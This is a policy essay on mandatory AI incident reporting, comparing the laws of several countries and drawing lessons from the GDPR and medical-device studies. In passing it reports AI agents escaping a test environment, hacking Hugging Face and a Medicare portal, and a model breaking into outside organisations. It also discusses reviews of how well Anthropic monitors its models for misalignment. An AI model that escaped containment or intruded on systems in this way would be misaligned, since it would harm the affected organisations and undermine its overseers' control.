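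Another common reply is that existing law already covers much of the harm. Britain based its policy on that idea. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that the government decided by 2022 to regulate the use of AI through existing regulators rather than regulate the technology itself. The government had already acknowledged that this could produce inconsistent rules and overlapping mandates. ChatGPT's release late that year raised concerns that the approach was insufficient. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most advanced models but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote.

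In the Medicare case, Australian authorities could ask whether OpenAI had broken existing law only once they knew there was something to investigate. A law against hacking punishes an intrusion but doesn't require the intruder to tell the victim. Having such laws is a good reason not to create new offences for every harm that AI might cause, but a much weaker reason not to require reports, since reports help the existing authorities do their work.

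### When only one company discloses

OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). That may well be true, but companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

Suppose two rival developers each discover that their newest model can help an unskilled person break into computer networks. If only one publishes the finding, customers will think its model is the more dangerous one. Journalists and politicians will question the company, and its lawyers will worry that a victim will use the finding in court. The disclosure benefits the public but harms the company that made it. Each developer is therefore better off staying silent whatever the other does, even if both would accept a rule that made them disclose together.

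An Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October showed how rivals can use a company's disclosure against it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for the breach. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the hearing that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, took this as a dig at OpenAI. However, Orr was criticising OpenAI for disclosing late, so the exchange also suggests that competition can reward a company for disclosing promptly.

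METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, gives better evidence that disclosure puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic let METR see extensive internal data and publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep back confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

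A law that made every developer publish such details would spread the burden evenly, but it might also speed up the race that worries the law's supporters. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid most of this problem, so the argument about rivals supports a duty to inform the government more strongly than a duty to inform the public. The argument also depends on the law covering the main competitors, because a company gains little from equal treatment if its strongest rival is exempt.

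Companies can solve part of the problem themselves by disclosing at the same time, as the four participants in METR's pilot did. But this arrangement lasts only as long as every participant finds it worthwhile. A company with unusually bad results has the strongest reason to leave, and officials most need to see those results.

### What a voluntary report can leave out

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models. One part argued that the risk from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, was low. METR reviewed that part using the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages from it, but removed nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's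 Risk Report*.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. It based that view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not overturn the conclusion that the risk was low, but they made the monitoring less reassuring. Monitoring will matter more as models improve, because their limited ability will offer less protection and companies will have to rely more on catching bad behaviour.

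The same assessment also contained a smaller discrepancy. Anthropic's published version said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version was less certain. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

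Mistakes can matter as well as omissions. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the same subject and found that the company had counted one missing staff survey response as a negative answer. METR thought the survey provided little evidence anyway, partly because the sample was small. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on what the company presented. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests.

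Some voluntary reports fare better. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) compared an unredacted report with supporting material and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. All these problems are visible because Anthropic let an outsider look, so they do not show that its reports are less complete than those of other developers.

They do show that readers of the public version can't tell which omissions matter. A legal duty to publish would not fix this if companies could still remove trade secrets. Requiring companies to give officials the full version would address it, provided the government employed people who could judge the evidence.

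### Might compulsion make reports less frank?

Anthropic's assessment also contained many admissions that a cautious lawyer might have cut. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, said the assessment ran to 186 pages and highlighted an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous material, that the company had not noticed earlier. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also admitted that agents had run without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources, and that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

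If every admission could lead to a fine, companies would probably write less and let lawyers choose the words. They might also stop giving outsiders generous access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has, and that it could not veto the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Few inspectors would learn as much from a compulsory form.

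In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects this kind of access as a substitute for oversight. Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to refuse the audit. METR has repeatedly found fault with Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that these ties have not made it uncritical. But a company could still end such an arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

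The argument about frankness is strongest against laws that punish companies for the failures they report. It is weaker against a law that sets a minimum for disclosure, lets companies say more, and punishes them only for staying silent or lying. Under such a law, reporting the eleven-month gap would be safer than hiding it. Companies would probably still be somewhat less candid, because their lawyers might worry that victims would use the report in a lawsuit.

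### Does reporting build trust, and does trust speed adoption?

Supporters of regulation often add that people will use AI more readily if they trust the rules. The surveys collected by Japan's study group fit this idea. Few respondents thought the existing rules made AI safe, and some people who avoided generative AI said proper monitoring and auditing would change their minds.

Surveys elsewhere find similar unease. Pearlman cites an August 2026 poll by JWS Research in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an opportunity. Australians learned of the Medicare breach a month later. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited.

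None of these surveys measured whether people used AI more after a reporting law took effect. The Japanese answers come closest, but they concern monitoring and auditing in general. Customers might not know or care about incident reports that a company files confidentially.

Reports that become public may reduce trust at first. News of the Medicare breach dominated Australian headlines and added to concern about AI. Some of the damage to trust came from the delay, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". Prompt reporting might therefore protect trust better than late reporting. But a steady run of incidents could still discourage people from using AI, so governments should not count on faster adoption to repay the cost of a reporting law.

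### Where a duty also needs a penalty

A reporting duty can close part of the information gap even without a penalty. Some companies stay silent because no law specifies whom to inform or how soon. OpenAI may have been one of them, since it offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, and Kwon later said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. A clear deadline and a named office might have been enough to get OpenAI to send its email sooner.

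The argument about rivals does require a penalty, because the honest developer is still at a disadvantage if other companies can ignore the duty without being punished. The law may even make this worse if customers come to believe that everyone has reported. The Japanese companies that ignored official surveys already had a legal duty to try to cooperate. To change such a company's decision, the expected penalty, which depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the size of the fine, has to be greater than what the company gains from silence.

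Australia has decided to require safety reports instead of relying on goodwill. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommended that the government consider compulsory reports with deadlines. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reported that the government announced on 10 November that it would require them and create a regulator. The plan includes "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that developers would also have to assess risks and accept third-party evaluation.

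Outside evaluation matters because a penalty for false or misleading reports is useless if nobody can detect them. METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with the private version only because Anthropic shared it. A regulator would need a legal right to the same material. The regulator would also have to distinguish deception from error. A company that miscounts one survey answer should have to correct it, but fining it would encourage its staff to report fewer numbers.

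## How could such a law slow innovation, and what do other regulated industries show?

A penalty strong enough to make a company report can also affect what it builds, whom it hires and whether it enters a market. AI reporting laws are too new for economists to have measured these effects over many years. The best figures come from French labour law, European data protection law and American medical device rules. All three differ from a law that covers a few very large developers and mainly requires reports, so applying their figures to AI requires care.

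### How the damage could happen

Some compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. Suppose keeping records, preparing reports and answering officials takes three people working all year. They would be 10% of the staff at a 30-person start-up, but 0.1% at a company with 3,000 employees. A law that covers only frontier developers spares the start-up this work, but can still affect it if it is a customer of one. A developer that has to report serious incidents may require its business customers to keep logs and pass on complaints, and it may raise its prices.

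A company may also spend money finding out whether the law covers it. Japan's bill will apply above performance and user thresholds that the government has not yet announced, so a growing Japanese developer cannot tell whether its next model will bring it under the law. *Stuck in translation*, an interview study of digital health, describes a similar problem at a start-up whose head did not know which class of medical device to choose. Other start-ups had advised the company to avoid heavily regulated routes as much as possible. Such advice can lead a company to build the product that is easiest to classify, even if another would help patients more.

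For the largest developers, expert time is scarcer than money. Few people understand a new model well enough to write a credible account of its dangers, and many of them are also responsible for testing it or making the next one safer. A long report takes time away from that work. The conflict is worst just after an accident, when the engineers who can explain it also have to bring it under control.

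Penalties can make managers more cautious than the law requires. A manager who approves a risky but useful product may get little of the profit if it succeeds and much of the blame if it breaks the law. The threat of prison for individuals, which Faisal reported was in the outline of Japan's bill, would worsen this imbalance.

Caution also affects some companies more than others. Some people interviewed for *Stuck in translation* argued that drug companies, which they thought had stricter processes, were holding back from digital health. This left more of the market to start-ups and other small companies, many of which launched products without contacting regulators first. Japan's study group had a similar worry about companies that obey the law carefully. A vague law could drive out the companies that a regulator would most like to see in the market.

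These burdens can help companies that are already large. Such companies have lawyers, they can survive a delay, and investors trust them to cope with an uncertain rule. A law could therefore raise a large company's costs and still leave it better off, because the company would face fewer competitors.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. Critics often accuse Anthropic of this because it asks for binding rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive has again asked the federal government to impose his proposals on all frontier AI companies, and that he has met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026).

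The argument is that large developers can bear the costs described above more easily than smaller rivals, so they may gain from rules that apply to everyone. They also know more about the technology than officials do, which tempts officials to adopt the developers' draft rules.

Sacks made a more specific complaint in October 2026 about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill used a compute threshold, covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sacks accepted that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). But he predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups. This is plausible if the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper.

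Defenders of these laws reply that if only the most advanced developers have to report, the cost falls on the companies accused of regulatory capture, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, rather than on start-ups. In Japan, Anthropic asked for duties on just those developers, while Google wanted safety standards to apply to every business regardless of size. Whatever Google's reasons, its version would do more to protect large companies from small competitors.

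A narrow law could still favour one large developer over another, or over a challenger about to cross the threshold. Anthropic, for example, already publishes long risk reports, so a duty to write them would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

Some supporters of regulation also worry about who writes the rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The critics have interests too, since Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm. Motives are therefore a poor guide to whether a rule is good. Lawmakers can learn more by working out which companies would bear the cost of each clause and asking smaller developers to check the answer.

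*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks opposes an approval regime and would rely on product liability to discipline developers. In an interview described in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". Japan's outline contains no approval regime, so his objection to one has less force there. Product liability and reporting duties can also coexist. Constantin notes that strict product liability rules start in Europe on 9 December 2026, and the EU already requires incident reports.

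### A threshold in French labour law

In France, a company with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023) asked whether companies invent less to stay below that threshold.

One study combined tax and patent records from 1994 to 2007 for 182,347 firms that had between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the sample. The share of firms with a patent rose steadily with firm size, but dropped just below 50 employees.

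Firms of that size might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so Aghion and colleagues also tested how exporting manufacturers responded when foreign demand for their products grew. A 10% larger market usually led to about 1.1% more patents, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less. They seem to have passed up opportunities because growth would have brought the extra duties.

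To estimate the loss for the whole economy, the researchers treated the duties as a tax on profit at a rate τ. In their model, patenting rises less steeply with size above the threshold than below it, and the ratio of the two slopes depends on the tax:

slope above ÷ slope below = (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1))

Here η measures how quickly further innovation becomes more expensive. The observed ratio was 0.949. With η at 1.5, the exponent is 2, so τ is about 2.6%. In the model, a tax of that size lowers total innovation by 5.7%, which cuts annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%.

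The 5.7% figure is much less certain than the drop below 50 employees. When Aghion and colleagues allowed for statistical error in the slopes, the middle half of their estimates ran from about 1% to 10.5%. About four-fifths of the loss came from existing firms innovating less, and about a tenth from fewer new firms. The firms near the threshold gave up small improvements, and the researchers found no significant fall in the 10% of patents that later inventors cited most often.

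The 5.7% figure is not a sound estimate for an AI reporting law, because the French duties affect every ordinary company that grows past 50 employees, while Japan's would affect a few providers for which a report is a small part of the cost of a model. The leading developers would lose far more by falling behind their rivals than by writing reports.

Behaviour near the threshold is more likely to recur. If Japan's duties begin at a certain number of users, a provider just below that number has a reason to stop signing up customers. If they begin at a certain level of performance, a smaller developer has a reason to stop improving its model just before it reaches that level. Companies have more reason to hold back if crossing the threshold suddenly requires them to test, report and accept inspections than if their duties grow gradually.

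### Start-up investment after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, is a useful comparison because it combines broad duties with heavy penalties and applies to foreign companies. A company that breaks it can be fined up to 4% of its annual revenue or 20 million euros, whichever is larger.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, studied investment in young technology companies from January 2014 to April 2019. They compared changes in the EU with changes in the United States to cancel out worldwide trends. After the GDPR, the number of monthly deals for EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to American ventures. *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), an announcement from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports a relative fall of about 31%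 for ventures that relied heavily on data and 30.3% for those no more than three years old.

An unusual boom in American deals could produce the same gap, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they compared the EU with the rest of the world. The larger effect on data-related ventures also suggests that the GDPR was responsible. The study's main limit is that its data end less than a year after the law took effect. The fall was largest in the first six months, and some investors may have been waiting to see how the authorities would enforce the law.

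Later work found that foreign investors were the most hesitant. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to American ventures. The fall for deals completed by EU investors was 12.98%, which was not statistically significant. American investors also became more willing to join European-led deals, so some of them found a partner who knew the local law instead of leaving. A revised version by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found that in European industries that depended more on data, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms.

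The 2025 study also explains why the law unsettled investors. Some of the law's requirements were general principles that courts had not fully tested, so nobody could be sure which products complied. Many start-ups relied on large platforms to show them how to comply, but many platforms announced their plans only around the day the law took effect.

Japan's law would leave most start-ups without direct duties, so a fall of a quarter is far too pessimistic a forecast. But companies that build on a foundation model depend on its developer much as those start-ups depended on platforms. These companies need to know early whether the developer will change its safeguards, prices or contract terms. A government can reduce this uncertainty by publishing its criteria well before the duties begin.

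### Apps that disappeared, and apps that never appeared

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47.2%.

Most of the apps that left had few users, and together they accounted for only 3.3% of usage. The loss of new apps matters more, because the number that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers apparently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so a rule that discouraged many weak ideas also discouraged good ones. Using a model, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. The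 estimate depends on how easily one app can replace another. If apps were much closer substitutes than the researchers assumed, the loss would be about 13%.

The study has no control group, because the GDPR applied to developers almost everywhere. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, as did 37.7% to 50% of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU. Either the law affected apps worldwide or something else was removing them.

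Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, think much of the drop in the number of apps on Google's store happened because Google began removing outdated apps in 2018, for the first time in ten years. The number started to fall more than a month before the GDPR took effect, and Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop.

This criticism seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps. It weakens the finding about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up didn't affect. Even in Apple's store, the timing of the drop only suggests that the GDPR caused it.

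The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. When asked what made compliance difficult, 85% mentioned administrative burdens, 48% extra costs and 36% a lack of knowledge about the law's details. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already finished. The survey is a rare measurement of abandoned projects, though it probably understates their number because it left out developers who had gone out of business.

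An AI reporting law would do much less of this kind of damage if it exempted small companies. The GDPR applied to one-person app businesses and restricted the use of personal data for advertising, which was how many of them earned money. Having to report on safety tests would not take away a developer's income. The app study is better evidence against extending the duties to everyone who builds on a foundation model, since nobody can predict which of thousands of small services will become valuable.

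### Waiting for approval of medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a high-risk medical device before a company can sell it. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared the first device of each new kind with those that followed. The first devices spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process. Stern roughly estimates that the extra wait costs a company at least 7% of the total cost of launching such a device. Small firms were less likely to be first with a new kind of device, perhaps because they could not afford the wait.

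Being first does not always bring this disadvantage. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* explains that drug makers have benefited from being first under the same regulator, and that patents can give a pioneer time to build market share before competitors arrive.

Stern found that FDA approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that they became meaningfully shorter once the agency published objective guidelines. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* explains Stern's distinction between uncertainty about how a product works and uncertainty about what an application must contain. Officials can reduce the second kind by publishing instructions, even if the technology is still unfamiliar.

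The seven-month delay shows a risk of requiring approval before release. Leading AI developers release models so often that a delay of that length could outlast a model's time as the best available. A law that only requires reports has no direct equivalent, because the company does not have to wait for an answer. The effect of guidelines does apply to reports, since a company that knows exactly what an incident report must contain can file it sooner and with less help from lawyers.

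Further evidence against approval comes from medical devices that American regulators deregulated. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers linked FDA records with patents and health insurance claims. After deregulation, companies, especially smaller and less experienced ones, produced more and better technology. More companies entered the market, and the prices of medical procedures fell. Severe adverse events did not increase, and they decreased for mature technologies and where companies faced greater liability.

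A brief from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, used an earlier version of this study to estimate the benefits that patients and others might be missing. These could reach $55 billion a year if the same relationship held for all 2,500 current types of device in the FDA's middle risk class. That assumption is doubtful, because regulators probably relaxed the rules first for devices they had good reason to consider safe.

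Rogers attributes the safety record partly to standards and liability, which replaced review before sale. This partly supports Sacks's preference for liability. It also supports incident reporting, which leaves companies free to release products and helps officials learn when something goes wrong. But a faulty device usually injures one patient at a time, and doctors can stop using it after the first cases. An AI model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon could harm a great many people in the first case.

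*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* is more favourable to testing. It compares medical devices under the looser European rules and the stricter American ones. Testing delayed devices and made them more expensive to introduce, but buyers learned more about which ones worked. In the study's economic model, American policy was indistinguishable from the best possible one, while the EU could have gained from more testing. Monitoring products after sale could have brought further benefits. These results can be reconciled with those of Rogers if testing is worth the delay and expense for unfamiliar products but not for familiar ones.

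Europe has since tightened its rules, but researchers still know little about the effect on innovation. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that, until recently, the evidence that delays reduced innovation came largely from companies' own reports. In a 2026 economic model, delays reduce innovation by shortening the useful life of patents. A patent's term begins when the company files for it, so every month of official assessment leaves less time to sell the device without competition. In the model, three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by 13.5%. A delay would probably hurt AI developers more by shrinking their lead over rivals than by using up their patent terms.

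### When rules lead to invention

Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that some regulations, such as environmental ones, can encourage innovation, an idea economists call the Porter hypothesis. A pollution limit, for instance, may force a factory to study how it uses materials, and its engineers may discover a process that wastes less.

The weak form of the hypothesis holds only that rules cause some useful invention, while the strong form holds that the invention more than repays the cost of compliance. The strong form is harder to believe, because a profit-seeking company should already be looking for such savings. It may still be true sometimes, since managers overlook some of them.

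*Impact of Regulatory Changes on Innovations in the Medical Device Industry* gives two examples of regulation that helped: American environmental rules, which accompanied growing competitiveness among manufacturers, and twentieth-century British drug regulation. It also warns that direct causes are hard to detect, partly because innovation may change long after the rules do. Competitiveness can also grow for reasons unrelated to pollution limits.

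Researchers have looked for similar benefits from employment law, with mixed results. Aghion and colleagues describe work by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, who found more innovation in American states that gave workers greater protection against dismissal. Employees may put more effort into new ideas if their employer cannot use the threat of dismissal to keep the rewards. But other economists studied the same changes in state law and found that productivity and employment fell. In Spain, innovation increased after the government relaxed a labour rule that applied only to companies above a certain size.

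When their export markets grew, French companies near the 50-employee threshold also became more likely to patent automation technology, which would let them produce more without hiring a fiftieth worker. The labour rules did cause invention, but much of its value to the companies may have come from avoiding those rules.

After the GDPR, the share of new apps requesting at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to a user's contacts, fell from about 50% to about 44%, which was closer to what the law's supporters wanted. Janßen and colleagues point out that part of this fall continued an earlier trend. Developers moved somewhat towards apps that collected less data, but they also launched far fewer apps.

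For AI, the most likely benefit of this kind is better monitoring. A company that had to quickly report incidents like the Medicare breach would have a reason to pay for software that could find them sooner, and other companies could then buy or copy that software. This would work only if companies also had a duty to monitor, since a reporting duty alone may discourage them from looking for incidents.

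Clear rules can also widen a market. A hospital may be more willing to buy an unfamiliar device if it can read the test results. The GDPR aimed partly to harmonise privacy law across the EU, which should have made it easier for a start-up to sell in several countries. The investment studies suggest that uncertainty outweighed this benefit in the first year, but they cannot show whether the benefit grew later.

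### Which kinds of innovation suffered

The laws in the studies with negative results all did more than require reports. The French rules created permanent bodies inside companies, the GDPR limited the use of data, and the FDA could keep a device off the market. No study here isolates the effect of a reporting duty. The table therefore shows what researchers measured separately from how far each result probably applies to a law covering a few very large developers.

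The French study is mostly about how much existing companies invent, so it does not fit neatly into any of the four meanings of stifled innovation. It appears under releases because a company that gives up small improvements has fewer to sell.

| Meaning of stifled innovation | What researchers found | How far it applies to a narrow AI reporting law |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer new firms** | New apps fell by 47.2% after the GDPR (Janßen and colleagues); more firms entered after American device rules became lighter (Rogers) | Weakly, if the law exempts small and downstream companies |
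| **Slower or costlier releases** | Pioneering devices waited 7.2 months longer (Stern); French labour rules lowered innovation by an estimated 5.7% (Aghion and colleagues) | Stern's delay applies to pre-release approval; the French result applies mainly to companies near a threshold |
| **Investment moving abroad** | Monthly EU venture deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States after the GDPR (Jia, Jin and Wagman) | Partly, because unclear rules can deter investors even from companies without direct duties |
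| **Slower adoption by users** | New apps launched after the GDPR attracted 45.3% less use, relative to the size of the market (Janßen and colleagues); device testing helped buyers judge quality (*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*) | Unclear, because fewer products would reduce use but better information could increase it |

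## What have the AI laws already in force done so far?

Economists have much less data on the AI laws than on the older laws in those studies, for which they could count patents, deals and apps. By early December 2026, no foundation model developer was publicly known to have paid a fine under the AI laws of the EU, California or South Korea, and New York's law had not taken effect.

| | Duties begin | Penalties possible from | Known enforcement by early December 2026 |
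|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, foundation models** | August 2025 | August 2026 | Requests for information; formal investigations reportedly planned |
| **California, SB 53** | January 2026 | January 2026 | No publicly known penalty |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | January 2027 | January 2027 | None; registration opened in November 2026 |
| **South Korea, AI Basic Act** | January 2026 | January 2027, unless the government extends the grace period | None |

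### The EU's code of practice

In the year before the European Commission could enforce the EU's duties on foundation models, developers had a voluntary code of practice on how to meet the AI Act's requirements. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the Commission, companies that sign the code have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in other ways. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

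Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Anthropic signed too. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* later put the number at 29. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and said it would show by other means that it met the transparency and copyright requirements. Meta refused to sign the code, claiming that it restricts innovation. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

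Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act. By refusing, Meta gave up a ready-made way to show that it complies. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The promise of lighter scrutiny does put pressure on companies to sign, but Meta's decision shows that a large developer could resist it.

### The first EU inquiries

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 soon gave the Commission reason to use its new enforcement powers. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, in which an agent had escaped its testing environment, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal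 requests for information.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

This is the clearest case so far of a legal power going further than voluntary cooperation, because officials could demand more after the voluntary answers fell short. The Commission has not said what the replies contain, so it is unclear whether officials learned anything important. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing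 the replies.

Any investigation will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research activities. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both companies were testing their models when the incidents happened. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) helps explain why both sides can have a point. The Act places some duties on developers of the riskiest models before those models reach the market, but tools that companies build only for their own use are largely outside any formal regulation. The answer may therefore depend on whether the developer was preparing the model for sale. A wide exemption for internal use would leave officials without authority over the stage at which these hacks occurred, but a narrow one would make developers account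 for experiments on models they may never release, which could slow their research.

### What the simplification package changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package left the existing duties on foundation models in place, although some people took it as a general postponement of the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it moved the deadlines for many high-risk systems, such as those that affect people's access to jobs or credit, to 2027 and 2028. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new deadline for the systems that the Act lists by their use.

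Other parts of the package made the law stricter. A ban on AI systems designed to generate realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material takes effect on 2 December 2026. The package also made the AI Office the only supervisor of certain systems built on foundation models and of AI within very large online platforms, according to the National Law Review. The EU gave relief mainly to companies that build or use AI for sensitive purposes, and it gave more power to the office that oversees the largest developers.

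### California's law and the hack it did not cover

Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and publish a transparency report before they deploy a new model. They also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

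The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports, but not the incident reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state shares those with the governor and legislators, sometimes in redacted form, and exempts them from public records requests. The office will start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incident reports, if any, developers have filed.

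The first prominent test of SB 53 showed how narrow its reporting duty is. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 might not have prevented the hack, but SB 53 did not require a report on an event that officials in Brussels considered serious enough to ask about.

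Checking the reports that do arrive is a separate problem. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) acknowledged that the law holds companies to their own safety commitments, but found no systematic way for the state to verify that they keep them. The group expected enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) was more favourable. It treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and calls for California to build its capacity to evaluate and to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

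California has already started to revise its approach. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 7 December legislators introduced several new bills, two of which the blogger Mowshowitz supports in *RTFB* (2026). AB 1 would build on SB 53, and SB 27 would go much further by limiting the computing power developers can use for AI research and making them wait before using a new model for that research. Mowshowitz accepts that SB 27 could seriously slow progress and considers that its purpose.

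A company that welcomed SB 53 as light and settled may therefore face stricter rules within two years. Critics can fairly call this a drawback of starting with a narrow law. But the new bills followed hacks and rapid advances in AI, and legislators would probably have reacted to those even if SB 53 had never passed.

### New York's law before its first day

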